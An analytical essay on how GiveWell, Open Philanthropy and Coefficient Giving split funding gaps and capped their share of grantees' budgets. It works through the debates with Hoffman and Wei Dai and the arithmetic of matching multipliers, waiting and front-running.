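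One possible reason was that Good Ventures could do more good with its last dollar than the top charities could. Hoffman found this plausible, but thought it implied that Good Ventures should give the top charities nothing, or at least cut its grants until the claim stopped being true. He also asked why the last dollar of such a large fund would be so valuable. If funders do more good per dollar as they grow, he argued, Open Philanthropy should have been giving money to even larger bodies, such as the Gates Foundation or the US National Institutes of Health. If they do less, smaller donors with equally good judgement could do more with an extra dollar, and Open Philanthropy should have been giving them money to spend as they liked.

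Karnofsky replied in the comments that he didn't think returns to scale were central, or that the question had one general answer. Open Philanthropy expected to do well with its last dollar because its staff were trying to become experts in giving money away, while most of its grantees were not. He also thought that, under several plausible views of the world, there was almost unlimited room for spending that would do more good than donations to the top charities. His reply avoids Hoffman's dilemma, since a funder can be better at choosing grants than both larger and smaller funders. It isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy was better, and Karnofsky said he was quite uncertain.

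In 2015, though, he thought that Good Ventures' last dollar would do slightly less good than a dollar given to the top charities. On that view, full funding would have put Good Ventures' own money to slightly better use. But it would also have pushed other donors' money into worse uses, and he guessed that this loss was larger.

The numbers from 2015 show what that guess required. Filling the whole pool of gaps would have cost Good Ventures another $44.4 million, and GiveWell expected about $15 million from other donors that season. Count a dollar to the top charities as worth 1, a dollar that Good Ventures saves as worth *v*, and a dollar that other donors spend elsewhere as worth *w*. If full funding drives every other donor away, splitting does more good when

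15 × (1 − *w*) > 44.4 × (1 − *v*).

If saved money was 90 per cent as good (*v* = 0.9), splitting was better as long as the other donors' alternatives were less than about 70 per cent as good as the top charities. If saved money was only 70 per cent as good, their alternatives had to be less than about 11 per cent as good. Karnofsky said he had a good sense of what most of these donors would otherwise have done, but he gave no figures. His answer is coherent, but it depends on two numbers that nobody outside could check.

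He also favored caution because the decision had been hurried and he worried that other donors would get used to leaving any cause that Good Ventures entered, which would be hard to undo. Rushed decisions often led Open Philanthropy to what he called "hacky" compromises, which wouldn't be ideal under any one set of assumptions but avoided the worst outcomes. A reader on the discussion site LessWrong, responding to *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, defended partial funding on similar grounds: someone who can't tell whether full funding or no funding is right may do well to settle in between. The reply there was that Good Ventures could have paid for everything for a few years and still had most of its money. That is true, since the entire 2015 pool came to less than 1 per cent of $10 billion, but donors' habits might not have recovered when Good Ventures changed its mind.

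### Was it needless bargaining?

Hoffman compared splitting to a defensive move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best if both cooperate but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. In this analogy, Good Ventures cooperates by filling the top charities' gaps, and other donors defect if they then take their money elsewhere. Hoffman saw no reason to guard against defection from the start. Good Ventures could fund the charities fully, survey past donors, watch what they did, and toughen its stance only if they defected.

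Karnofsky rejected the comparison. He said GiveWell had been trying to reach roughly the split it would have agreed on in a friendly conversation with all the individual donors, had one been possible. Another commenter, who consulted for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that if two donors like the same charity but have different second choices, full cooperation would not mean that one of them pays for everything. Hoffman's answer credited Shulman with the point about carry-over, so the commenter was almost certainly Shulman.

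Hoffman answered that donors could tell each other what they had given, and that Good Ventures could correct any excess by giving less the following year. Good Ventures could also start by funding the part of the gap it didn't expect others to fill, then add more if the charity still fell short. These are workable ways to avoid overfunding a charity, but they are also funging, which GiveWell had ruled out. Hoffman was content with funging, so the two sides disagreed about whether crowding out other donors does any harm.

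An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that had received an Open Philanthropy grant, offered some evidence of harm. As he understood it, a fair number of donors had already stopped funding the work that Good Ventures liked because they assumed Good Ventures would eventually pay for it. Hoffman was baffled that GiveWell's 2015 post had left this out if it was true. He had the impression that other people's donations were still growing. A further comment noted that GiveWell had often discussed the danger of driving donors away, and that donors who look for unfilled gaps will naturally leave a cause that someone else is funding. Hoffman agreed that GiveWell had discussed the danger, but said it hadn't shown that giving had fallen. He seems to have been right, and the replies to him didn't show a fall either.

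He conceded that it might make sense for Good Ventures to promise only enough to fill the gap that would remain if other donors' giving kept growing as expected. That would discourage those donors from shirking without leaving much unfunded. But he thought a 50 per cent share fell far short of filling that gap.

### The charge of misleading donors

Hoffman also thought partial funding gave people the false impression that Good Ventures considered the top charities one of the best uses of its money and that there wasn't enough money to fill their gaps. He called this "funding gap theater" and proposed that GiveWell offer refunds to donors who felt misled.

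Karnofsky replied that GiveWell had been open about why the gaps remained. He doubted that most donors based their giving on Open Philanthropy's opinions, or had even heard of it. He thought they believed their donations would provide bed nets that people would not otherwise get, which he considered about as close to the truth as a simple account could be. Hoffman expected few donors to accept a refund, but thought offering one would show that GiveWell wanted to cooperate. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy was very unlikely to spend much time on a project that would do little more than send that signal.

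The donors' simple account was right for a single December. But carry-over undermines it, because under yearly splitting Good Ventures might well have bought many of the missing nets a year later. Karnofsky's reply to Hoffman did not address this.

Hoffman had guessed at further motives, including a wish to stop GiveWell and its charities from becoming dependent on one donor. That is one of the most obvious reasons to cap a funder's share of a charity's budget, but Karnofsky wrote that it had played no part in the reasoning behind splitting.

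### Half, 80 per cent or more

Hoffman tested the 50 per cent figure by comparing what each side could afford. If Good Ventures gave away 5 per cent of $10 billion a year, that would be $500 million. GiveWell had moved about $40 million from other donors in 2015. On that basis, Good Ventures' fair share was 500/540, or about 93 per cent. He expected the figure to fall but stay well above 80 per cent.

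The comparison is lopsided. The $500 million was Good Ventures' budget for *all* its giving, including criminal justice, animal welfare and AI, while the $40 million was only what other donors gave through GiveWell. Hoffman called the estimate very rough and suggested surveying donors about their total charity budgets. The answer would make a large difference:

| Part of their giving that donors send through GiveWell | Their total giving, if $40m goes through GiveWell | Good Ventures' share by ability to pay |
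|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40m | 93% |
| 32% | $125m | 80% |
| 10% | $400m | 56% |
| 8% | $500m | 50% |

Hoffman's other check did use the same measure for Good Ventures and individual donors, the share of their yearly giving that went to the top charities. Good Ventures was giving these charities about $50 million, or 10 per cent of its yearly budget. By the same standard, someone who earned $80,000 and gave away $8,000 of it would owe them $800. Hoffman guessed that GiveWell's donors were already giving substantially more than this. If they were sending a third of their donations through GiveWell, which seems quite possible for people who follow its research, his figure of 80 per cent was about right.

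Karnofsky defended 50 per cent as within the range of what might be fair over the long term. He expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. A share based on current giving would also have rewarded donors for holding back. He added that an obviously arbitrary number made the commitment credible, since people could see that it did not depend on what they gave.

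This explains why GiveWell wanted a fixed, round number, but 80 per cent would also have been fixed and nearly as round. The case for half depends on the forecast of growth. By Hoffman's measure, if GiveWell's donors were giving $125 million a year to all causes, that total would have had to quadruple to justify an even split. The promise was also a weak commitment, because it lasted only one season. Karnofsky answers the objection that Good Ventures should have based its share on current donations, but 50 per cent is still only one defensible guess among several.

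In 2022, a reader of Hoffman's series offered another defence of partial funding. The reader argued that most donors are much worse than GiveWell at finding good charities, so those whom Good Ventures crowds out may give badly or not at all. If Good Ventures paid for everything until its money ran out, GiveWell would have nothing to recommend to the public in the meantime and might have few followers left when it needed them. This is a good reason to leave some room for other donors, but leaving them a fifth of the gap might keep GiveWell's audience together as well as leaving them half.

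### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital currency, later asked how anyone knew that half was the best ratio. He described splitting as Good Ventures' current policy, although Good Ventures had stopped using the formula by then. He accepted that individual giving might grow over time, but said that more large donors might also appear, in which case it wasn't clear that 50 per cent was fairer in the long run than 80. He didn't argue for a particular figure, but thought so much money was at stake that somebody should investigate properly. A reader of Hoffman's post made a similar complaint, saying that if better information were worth only 1 per cent of the total funding, it would be worth about $100 million.

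Wei Dai saw some advantages in large funders paying a larger share. If people could count on them to fund the best charities, more might go to work there. Small donors would have a reason to look for new opportunities, acting as scouts for the large funders, whereas the half-filled funding gaps at well-known charities were taking money that might have started new ones. A charity might come to depend too heavily on its main funder, but he thought the funder could address this by warning the charity early and withdrawing slowly.

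One respondent addressed Karnofsky's claim that displaced donors would do less good. GiveWell was moving some $30 million to $40 million a year from small donors, and the respondent guessed that most of it came from people outside the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. If Good Ventures filled the current gaps, GiveWell could recommend other charities. The effect on displaced donors would depend on whether they trusted GiveWell's research in general or were attached to particular charities and their low cost per life saved. This affects *w* in the comparison above. GiveWell had left most of GiveDirectly's 2015 gap out of the pool it was splitting, so displaced donors willing to follow GiveWell to cash transfers would have had plenty of room to give.

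Wei Dai replied that small donors could give to a fund run by GiveWell or Open Philanthropy and let its staff coordinate the spending. That would suit donors who trust the staff, but not those who want to choose a specific charity and avoid supporting the funder's other projects.

Another respondent doubted that there was much to gain, because new charities could already apply to several grant programmes, small donors could easily give through GiveWell, and coordination among large funders, researchers and charities already took too much time. This is a fair answer to the worry about new charities, provided that those programmes had enough money. It doesn't bear on whether Good Ventures should have paid half or 80 per cent, because a funder can change a fixed percentage without negotiating with anyone. A third suggestion was an invitation-only spreadsheet in which donors would show how much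 weight they gave to different considerations. Nobody in the discussion tried to estimate the best ratio.

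## Where did the 50 per cent guideline for grantees come from, and how firm is it?

GiveWell began to worry about its own reliance on a single funder two years before it worked out splitting. In September 2013 it was growing fast, and Good Ventures might have paid for much of the growth if there had been no other way to fund it. Both organisations thought it would be a bad idea for Good Ventures to pay for too much, and GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) gives two reasons.

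One reason for limiting Good Ventures' share of GiveWell's budget was independence. The two organisations agreed on most things, but each wanted to be able to walk away if they came to disagree strongly enough. If Good Ventures supplied too much of the budget, GiveWell would have to cut staff if it lost that money, and would find it hard to act independently. The other reason was accountability. GiveWell wanted to serve large numbers of donors, and raising money from individuals gave it an incentive to do so. It also didn't want people to think its main job was serving Good Ventures.

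A reader, Jonathan Kaufelt, suggested that Good Ventures could guarantee GiveWell a fixed income for some years after a split. GiveWell replied that it had discussed this with Good Ventures. The guarantee would have partly solved the first problem but would not have helped with the second, and it would have cost Good Ventures much more.

### GiveWell's limits on its own funders

GiveWell planned to consider what kind of organisation it would be without Good Ventures, and to raise about 80 per cent of that organisation's budget from other donors. It put its generalist staff in this core budget, because losing them would hurt most. Good Ventures could pay in full for things GiveWell could more easily give up, such as specialist consultants.

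In October 2013, GiveWell expected core expenses of about $1.2 million over 12 months, of which Good Ventures would cover $240,000, or 20 per cent. Good Ventures would also pay about $100,000 for specialised research that didn't count towards the limit. With that included, its share would be about 26 per cent.

With the limit in place, GiveWell was about $350,000 short of its projected expenses, having doubled its full-time staff that year from five to ten. Karnofsky wrote that if other donors didn't make up the difference, GiveWell might slow its hiring or ask Good Ventures for more. He expected that relying heavily on Good Ventures would change GiveWell's work. It would probably spend less time on proven charities, and it might investigate causes that Good Ventures found more promising and write more for foundations with their own staff than for individuals.

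That December the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a solution. Good Ventures would put perhaps $5 million into a separate fund, legally bound to match donations to GiveWell dollar for dollar. GiveWell would have a secure source of money but would still need to please the people who used its research. GiveWell answered that 50 per cent from Good Ventures "would be too high". A match of one dollar for every four would have kept Good Ventures at 20 per cent, but would also have prevented it from giving more if individuals gave too little. GiveWell wanted to keep that option open, so it was prepared to exceed its own 20 per cent limit.

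In August 2014, GiveWell planned to keep asking Good Ventures for 20 per cent of GiveWell's operating expenses (*August 2014 board meeting*, 2014). It changed the policy in mid-2015, when the Open Philanthropy Project, then still part of GiveWell, had grown to about half of those expenses. *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* announced that GiveWell would ask Good Ventures for up to 20 per cent of the cost of its work on top charities and up to 50 per cent of Open Philanthropy's costs. With expenses split evenly between the two, Good Ventures could pay up to 35 per cent of the total.

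The staff also wanted to limit any individual donor to 10 per cent of total expenses, according to GiveWell's *Explanation of change in our request for funding from Good Ventures*, a paper for its board. With Good Ventures at 35 per cent, GiveWell would need at least seven other donors to cover its costs. One past donation exceeded the new limit, so GiveWell expected to give away about $250,000 of its own unrestricted money.

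The same paper put the 2015 request to Good Ventures at about $1.2 million, five times the previous year's $240,000. The real increase was smaller, because Good Ventures had also provided about $650,000 for research outside the old limit.

GiveWell's only explanation for the higher rate was Open Philanthropy's growth. The higher rate also fits the reasons from 2013, since Open Philanthropy worked mainly for large donors and had less need to stay accountable to small ones. GiveWell had now capped one funder's share of a budget at half, some months before it recommended that Good Ventures split the top charities' funding gaps in half.

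### From limiting its funders to limiting its grants

Open Philanthropy at first sounded much less cautious as a grantmaker. When its staff published suggestions for individual donors in December 2015, Open Philanthropy warned that the list was short partly because it often recommended "filling the entire funding gap with a single grant". It repeated the remark in later years, including in its fifth annual list in December 2019.

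A funder can fill a charity's whole funding gap and still keep to a cap on its share of the budget, if the charity has enough other income. But the remark rules out a general policy of splitting, under which Open Philanthropy would have left part of each gap for others.

Some charities were on the 2015 list for reasons much like GiveWell's own. Open Philanthropy planned to give $1 million a year for three years to the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. The think tank had said it would ideally take no more than $2 million a year in unrestricted money from any one source, and Open Philanthropy didn't want it to become reliant on its grants. Chloe Cockburn, who ran the criminal justice programme, had recommended $1.75 million for the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which was trying to raise more than $10 million. She would have recommended $5 million if the programme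 had not been limiting its spending, but would still have wanted to leave room for other donors. She thought the group would benefit from a more varied donor base, so money from an individual would probably help it more than the same amount added to Open Philanthropy's grant.

In another entry, Open Philanthropy was planning to match up to $1 million in gifts to Fed Up, a campaign on American monetary policy, to give other funders an incentive to take an interest in the subject. For other entries, the reason was simply that the staff had other priorities or had not yet looked into how a charity would use more money.

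By December 2016, half the budget had become a practical limit for at least one grantee. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, wrote in its suggestions that year that it already paid for roughly half the budget of Compassion in World Farming USA. He thought the group could use more, but he wanted to avoid being "the overwhelming funder of any group". He was also restricted by the public support test, a US tax rule that requires many charities to show that enough of their money comes from a broad public. He thought that Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, could also raise salaries and expand more easily if it did not have a "fragile support base".

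Other funders didn't always fill the gap Open Philanthropy left for them. It had given $1.3 million to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former American officials, expecting other organisations to meet the rest of the panel's needs through 2017. They hadn't done so, and Open Philanthropy was considering a larger grant.

It is hard to infer a rule from the sizes of these grants. Open Philanthropy admitted that when a charity could use a wide range of amounts, it often chose the exact figure "non-systematically and somewhat arbitrarily". Nick Beckstead, a member of staff, described an internal debate about how generous to be towards several AI safety and effective altruism organisations. He favoured larger grants than his colleagues did, and thought this disagreement was a large part of the reason those groups had funding gaps. An outsider who saw Open Philanthropy fund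 less than a charity's full budget could easily have assumed it was applying a cap, when the amount was a compromise between colleagues.

The clearest statement of the guideline is in Muehlhauser (2017), *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, a March list of problems on which Open Philanthropy wanted outside research. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, wrote that Open Philanthropy typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, because the organisation's total funding would then be "fragile". It had "sometimes taken" the approach of filling a gap only until it matched all other donors combined, which is the most a strict cap of half would allow. But Muehlhauser had several doubts about this approach, including whether it gave some donors a reason to wait and others a reason to give early. He described the guideline as a usual practice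 that he wanted help with, not as a fixed policy.

### Did the cap come from splitting?

Muehlhauser's post can give the impression that Open Philanthropy took splitting from GiveWell and applied it to its own grantees. He put the guideline in a section on coordination between donors, just after the Alice and Bob example and the choice between funging, matching and splitting. Karnofsky, who had defended splitting for GiveWell, was now running Open Philanthropy, and both organizations made recommendations to Good Ventures. Both rules also used the figure of one half. In its 2015 post on giving now or later, GiveWell had written that Open Philanthropy would need to consider other donors' incentives and would therefore often decline to fill a whole funding gap.

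In an online discussion about donating to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, Bollard wrote that the splitting policy applied "to GiveWell top charities only". For other organisations, Open Philanthropy weighed the pros and cons of leaving room for other donors case by case, including how those donors were likely to behave. It often avoided supplying too high a percentage of a budget, and loose spending targets for each cause sometimes limited its grants. Otherwise it generally filled the funding gaps it considered important.

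His account is persuasive partly because the two reasons can lead to different grants. A new organisation in an obscure field may have no other likely donors. A large funder concerned about other donors' incentives can then cover its whole budget, an exception GiveWell allowed in 2015. But a funder concerned about fragility would worry about this organisation most, because nobody could replace the funder if it left.

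In the reverse case, a popular charity has already raised three quarters of its budget from thousands of people. A funder worried about incentives would hesitate to fill the remaining quarter, since small donors might decide that the charity no longer needed them, but a funder worried about fragility could fill it without much concern. Open Philanthropy's habit of filling whole funding gaps fits a concern about fragility much better, at least for charities with other sources of income.

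The dates also suggest that the guideline did not come from splitting. Muehlhauser's worry about fragile funding is close to the first reason GiveWell gave in September 2013, before Good Ventures had split any charity's funding gap. Hoffman guessed that splitting was meant to prevent dependence, but Karnofsky told him that this had played no part. In his longer series, Hoffman considered two versions of this explanation: that the top charities might do worse if they depended on one donor, and that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy wanted to protect their own independence. He doubted that the first applied equally to all the top charities, since their funding situations differed.

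The guideline therefore more likely came from GiveWell's limit on its own reliance on Good Ventures. No one at Open Philanthropy seems to have said so in writing, so the evidence is the similar reasoning behind the two policies and Karnofsky's involvement in both. The splitting debate still had some influence. Muehlhauser drew on it to describe what might go wrong with a cap, and Bollard considered other donors' reactions in his case-by-case approach.

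The figure of one half is harder to trace. GiveWell thought half was too much for itself in 2013 and accepted it for part of its budget in 2015, and neither it nor Open Philanthropy published a calculation behind the number. Half is an obvious place to set a limit, because beyond it one funder gives more than everybody else together, but a charity's exposure rises gradually through that point. If a funder providing a share *s* of the budget leaves, the remaining donors must multiply their giving by 1/(1 − *s*) to replace it. The multiple is 1.25 for a 20 per cent funder, 2 for a 50 per cent funder, 3 for one that provides two thirds, and 20 for one that provides 95 per cent. A charity worried about losing its main funder has good reason to avoid the top of that range, but no special reason to stop at 50 per cent rather than 45 or 60.

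### Karnofsky's account in 2021

In episode 110 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, a listener's question asked Karnofsky about Open Philanthropy's rule against providing too much of an organisation's money (Wiblin and Harris, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, 26 August 2021). Karnofsky said it had "always just been a nervousness thing". He had seen people online claim that Open Philanthropy refused ever to go above 50 per cent, and he compared the spread of such claims to a game of telephone. Open Philanthropy provided more than half of the money for many effective altruism organisations, and sometimes 95 per cent.

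He did think that having only one funder was unhealthy. Such a grantee answers to very few people and has little freedom, because its staff have never built up another source of money and worry that they could lose everything by annoying the funder. Eight years earlier, as the head of an organisation that could have come to depend on Good Ventures, he had described much the same danger.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, went further. He thought organisations should almost never let themselves become that dependent, because the funder would in effect be managing them while knowing much less about their work. His employer, 80,000 Hours, disclosed in the introduction that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.

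Karnofsky also described another way Open Philanthropy sometimes set the size of a grant. Its staff would estimate how much money was available from all the "longtermist" funders who might support an organisation, meaning those focused on humanity's long-run future. Open Philanthropy would then pay a fair share of the cost, equal to its share of that money. He said this had often been nearer two thirds than a half, which implies that Open Philanthropy had about twice as much to give as the others combined. He thought the share might fall a good deal in future.

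Suppose an organisation needs $3 million and other funders are willing to give $1 million. If Open Philanthropy's fair share is two thirds, it gives the remaining $2 million. Under a strict cap of half the organisation's funding, it can only match the others' $1 million, which leaves the organisation $1 million short.

This is a different idea of fairness from the one GiveWell used in 2015, when it wanted a share that did not depend on what others were expected to give. The newer calculation is closer to Hoffman's comparison of what each side could afford. It also conflicts with the aim of limiting dependence, because the less money other funders have, the larger the fair share becomes and the more the grantee relies on one source.

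If Manifund's estimates of AI safety funding reflected the money available to a typical organisation, Coefficient Giving's fair share would be about 72 per cent for 2025 and 54 per cent for 2026. The estimates are an imperfect guide because money spent can differ from money available, and not every funder will consider every organisation.

*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* informally estimates that, in practice, the share was often about 80 per cent among AI safety organisations that could take Good Ventures' money. This agrees with Karnofsky's description, and a share that high would be impossible under a firm cap of half.

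### Coefficient Giving's current position

Coefficient Giving has no published, organisation-wide limit on its share of a grantee's budget. Its guidance for grantees, *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, limits indirect costs to 10 per cent of direct costs at universities and typically to 15 per cent elsewhere, but doesn't limit how much of an organisation's income may come from Coefficient. Its December 2025 suggestions for individual donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025) don't mention a limit either, and no longer include the old remark about filling entire gaps.

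Coefficient Giving does have a written guideline for one programme, which funds "effective giving" organisations that persuade people to donate to unusually cost-effective charities. In the *RFP on Effective Giving*, a call for applications due in June 2026, the staff wrote that they aimed to provide "at most 50% of operational funding" for more established organisations and were comfortable providing more for newer ones. "Operational funding" presumably excludes the donations that these groups collect and pass on to charities. The staff did not define "established", and the limit is an aim, so they have plenty of discretion.

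They had used the same wording in an earlier call, *Request for proposals effective giving*, and the results suggest that they used that discretion. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) lists 11 grants totalling about $1.57 million. One gave $17,500 to Effective Altruism New Zealand, a long-standing group with one full-time employee, to cover its core operating expenses for a year. Taken literally, that means the grant supplied far more than half of the group's budget. The sum is so small that the group may have had other costs and other donors, but the description does not suggest that 50 per cent was a strict limit.

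Established groups in this field may also struggle to find the other half. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, argued that Coefficient is essentially the only funder of note for effective giving organisations. He runs an advisory firm and a small fund that could gain if donors looked beyond Coefficient, an interest he disclosed. He also somewhat overstates the case, since Basnak reported that the Livelihood Impact Fund and two donors from a group called Meta Charity Funders had supported the first call. Still, the only Coefficient programme known to have written down the 50 per cent guideline works in a field where, by his account, grantees have hardly any other funders to ask.

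Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published shortly before the organization changed its name, is the most recent general account for AI safety. Its staff wrote that many of their top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. They had occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts one for one, to encourage grantees to find more supporters. They described the limit as the grantees' own preference, as it had been for GiveWell in 2013. That may well be accurate, but the staff were trying to recruit new donors, and a grantee's need for outside money is a good argument for giving.

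Coefficient Giving is also willing to be a very large early funder. In its 2026 *Request for Proposals* for "Launchpad Funds", it offered grants of $10 million to more than $50 million to new or growing funds in global health and wellbeing, including ones that did not yet have a main supporter. It set no limit on its share of their money, but required applicants to show that they could attract and spend at least $100 million from other funders over the next several years.

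## What does a cap do to the value of another donor's gift?

Under a strict budget-share cap, another donor's gift can draw extra money from the dominant funder or replace money the funder would have given anyway. Which of these happens depends on how much the organisation has raised from everyone else.

Suppose the organisation can use *N* in a year, other donors give *D*, and the funder will provide at most a share *s* of the total. If the funder gives *F*, its share is *F*/(*F* + *D*). To keep this at or below *s*, it can give no more than *D* × *s*/(1 − *s*). It also has no reason to give more than the funding gap, *N* − *D*. If it gives as much as both limits allow, its grant is

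min(*N* − *D*, *D* × *s*/(1 − *s*)).

The two limits are equal when *D* = (1 − *s*)*N*. While other donors give less than this, the cap is the tighter limit and the organisation receives *D*/(1 − *s*) in total. Each outside dollar then adds 1/(1 − *s*) dollars to the total, which is $2 for a cap of half and $3 for a cap of two thirds. Once other donors give more than (1 − *s*)*N*, the gap is the tighter limit, and another outside dollar only saves the funder a dollar.

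The table uses illustrative figures for an organisation that can use $2.5 million and a funder with a cap of half.

| Others give | Most the cap allows | Funding gap | Funder's grant | Total | Effect of one more outside dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0m | $1.0m | $1.5m | $1.0m | $2.0m | adds $2 |
| $1.25m | $1.25m | $1.25m | $1.25m | $2.5m | adds nothing |
| $1.6m | $1.6m | $0.9m | $0.9m | $2.5m | adds nothing |

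If other donors raise their giving by $600,000, from $1.0 million to $1.6 million, the organisation gains $500,000, all of it from the first $250,000 of the increase.

The last column shows the multiplier, which is how much an organisation's total funding changes when an outside donor gives one more dollar. It includes the donor's own dollar, so a one-for-one match has a multiplier of 2. Writers on this subject often count only the funder's money, which makes their figures lower by one.

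### Why a high share does not mean a high multiplier

A higher cap gives a larger multiplier, but over a shorter range:

| Cap | Multiplier while the cap binds | Outside money needed before an organisation that can use $2.5m is full |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $1.25m |
| 66.7% | 3 | $0.83m |
| 80% | 5 | $0.5m |
| 95% | 20 | $0.125m |

If a strict cap had determined the size of the grants in which Open Philanthropy provided 95 per cent of the money, each outside dollar would have drawn another $19 from it. An organisation that could use $2.5 million but had raised only $100,000 elsewhere would have received $1.9 million, leaving it $500,000 short because it lacked another $25,000 in outside gifts. A funder willing to pay for 95 per cent of an organisation is unlikely to have let that happen. More likely, the organisation raised what it could and Open Philanthropy filled the gap, in which case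 the multiplier would have been close to zero.

Karnofsky's two-thirds share depended on how much money all the likely funders had, which one small gift barely changes. If the funder's staff settled on a $2 million grant on that basis and kept to it, an outside dollar would have added one dollar to the charity's budget, as under splitting. It would have added three dollars only if the staff had required a dollar from other donors for every two the funder gave.

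### When the cap is loose

Open Philanthropy's guideline was loose, so an outside donor could rarely be sure what had limited a particular grant. For a guideline of one half, let *p* be the probability that the cap is the limit and *q* the probability that the gap is. In the remaining cases, the grant is fixed for some other reason, such as a spending target for the whole cause, and does not respond to the gift. The multiplier is 2 in the first case, 0 in the second and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is

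2*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*) = 1 + *p* − *q*.

Hypothetically, a donor who thinks *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent should expect each dollar to add $1.20. If the donor instead thinks *p* is 20 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, the expected addition is 70 cents. The multiplier reaches 2 only if the donor is certain that the cap is what limits the funder's grant.

Nobody has published estimates of *p* and *q*, but Open Philanthropy's staff have given some idea of them. Bollard has said that the share of a group's budget he could provide was often a major factor in his farm animal welfare grants, though not necessarily the limiting one. That suggests *p* was well above zero and well below one. He also said he avoided setting a target for a group's total revenue, largely because it would discourage other funders from giving and grantees from fundraising. Topping up every grantee to a target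 makes *q* high, so his practice should have kept it low. Karnofsky's view that donors got some multiplier, but less than one-to-one, also implies *p* was larger than *q*.

### Does the cap double small donations?

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have used the guideline to argue that small donations are worth more than they seem. One reasoned that if GiveWell had already provided half of the Against Malaria Foundation's money, another $100 from a small donor would let GiveWell give $100 more. The same writer also described a pessimistic case, in which the charity would raise all the money it can use even without the small donor, so the $100 is in effect a gift to GiveWell or to Moskovitz.

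Both versions can be right, depending on *D*. The optimistic one applies when an organisation has too little outside money to get everything it needs, and the pessimistic one applies when it has more than enough. Neither fits the Against Malaria Foundation very well, because the guideline was for Open Philanthropy's grantees, not GiveWell's top charities.

Another contributor had heard that Open Philanthropy often provided 66 per cent of a grantee's budget, and concluded that a dollar from another donor should therefore unlock two more. A defender of small donations replied that Open Philanthropy could simply fill the whole budget if that seemed valuable enough. He guessed that a dollar usually unlocked less than one more. His view seems more plausible, because the 66 per cent figure doesn't show what would have happened if others had given more.

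Open Philanthropy made a more direct claim in 2025, writing that when AI safety grantees aim to take only a minority of their money from one source, another funder's dollar can unlock about one dollar from Good Ventures. The cap binds here too, but the grantee sets it. The match happens only if the grantee still needs money and would actually turn down a larger grant, and if Good Ventures is ready to give more.

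Even a real match is worth less than it sounds, because the funder's extra money has to come from somewhere. Let a dollar do *a* units of good at the organisation and *b* units in the funder's next best use, and let *m* be the multiplier. The organisation gains *m* dollars and the funder's other grants lose *m* − 1, so the donor's dollar achieves

*ma* − (*m* − 1)*b* = *a* + (*m* − 1)(*a* − *b*).

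If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, a one-for-one match raises the value of the gift from 1 to 1.2, not to 2. If the gift only replaces the funder's money, *m* is 0 and the dollar achieves 0.8, the value of the funder's next best use. When *a* and *b* are equal, the multiplier makes no difference. Setting *b* at 0.8 assumes the funder will eventually spend its money well. A donor who thinks the funder has more money than it will ever use would set *b* near zero, and should care a great deal about the multiplier.

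Open Philanthropy also said that it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It gave several reasons besides the implicit match, including that some of these grants would support work Good Ventures chose not to fund. A one-for-one match could explain the whole advantage only if a dollar at the organisation did 1.5 to 3 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar in AI safety. This is possible if the cap is holding back the organisation's growth, but most of the advantage then comes from finding such an organisation.

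### Waiting and front-running

So far the funder has acted last, after seeing what everyone else gave, so other donors can take advantage by choosing when to give. Muehlhauser worried in 2017 that some donors would have reason to "wait us out", to make the organisation's funding gap look larger than it was, and others to "front-run us", to make Open Philanthropy seem to have more room to match. The two worries apply to organisations at different points in the formula.

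When outside money is scarce and the cap limits the funder's grant, a donor can add more to the organisation's budget by giving before the funder decides. In the earlier example, suppose others have given $1.0 million and one more donor plans to give $250,000. If that donor gives first, the funder gives $1.25 million and the organisation gets the full $2.5 million. If the donor gives after the funder has decided, the funder gives only $1.0 million and the organisation gets $2.25 million.

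A donor does better to wait when outside money is plentiful. Suppose others have given $1.25 million and the last donor has $350,000. If the donor gives before the funder, the funder reduces its grant to $900,000. If the donor waits, the funder gives $1.25 million, the organisation has all the money the funder thinks it can use, and the donor can spend the $350,000 elsewhere. A donor who thinks the organisation can use more, as the supporter of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative did in 2014, can still give the $350,000 afterwards and bring the total to $2.85 million.

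A donor close to the threshold has to guess whether the cap or the funding gap limits the dominant funder's grant. If it is the cap, waiting loses the organisation matching money. If it is the gap, giving early saves the funder money that the donor may have wanted it to spend. The organisation's fundraisers would want to tell the funder about every pledge while the cap is the limit, and as little as possible once the gap is.

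Some front-running would get an organisation its money sooner but no more of it in total. If a donor brings forward $250,000 from next year, the funder's grant rises by $250,000 this year and falls by the same amount next year, provided that the cap binds in both years. A funder could make front-running less effective by measuring its share over several years. This would not stop donors from waiting, because their early gifts would still reduce the grant to an organisation with plenty of outside money.

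### Publishing the match in advance

A formal match removes the reason to wait, since an early gift never reduces the funder's contribution. Open Philanthropy tried this in 2023 with EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them. For six months, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed support for the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund with a match of $2 for every $1 other donors gave, up to $3.5 million per fund.

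Until outside donors had given a fund $1.75 million, the match worked like a strict cap of two thirds, with a multiplier of 3. After that, the match was used up and each extra dollar added only one dollar. Under a strict cap, the multiplier would have stayed at 3 until the fund had all the money it could use, then dropped to 0.

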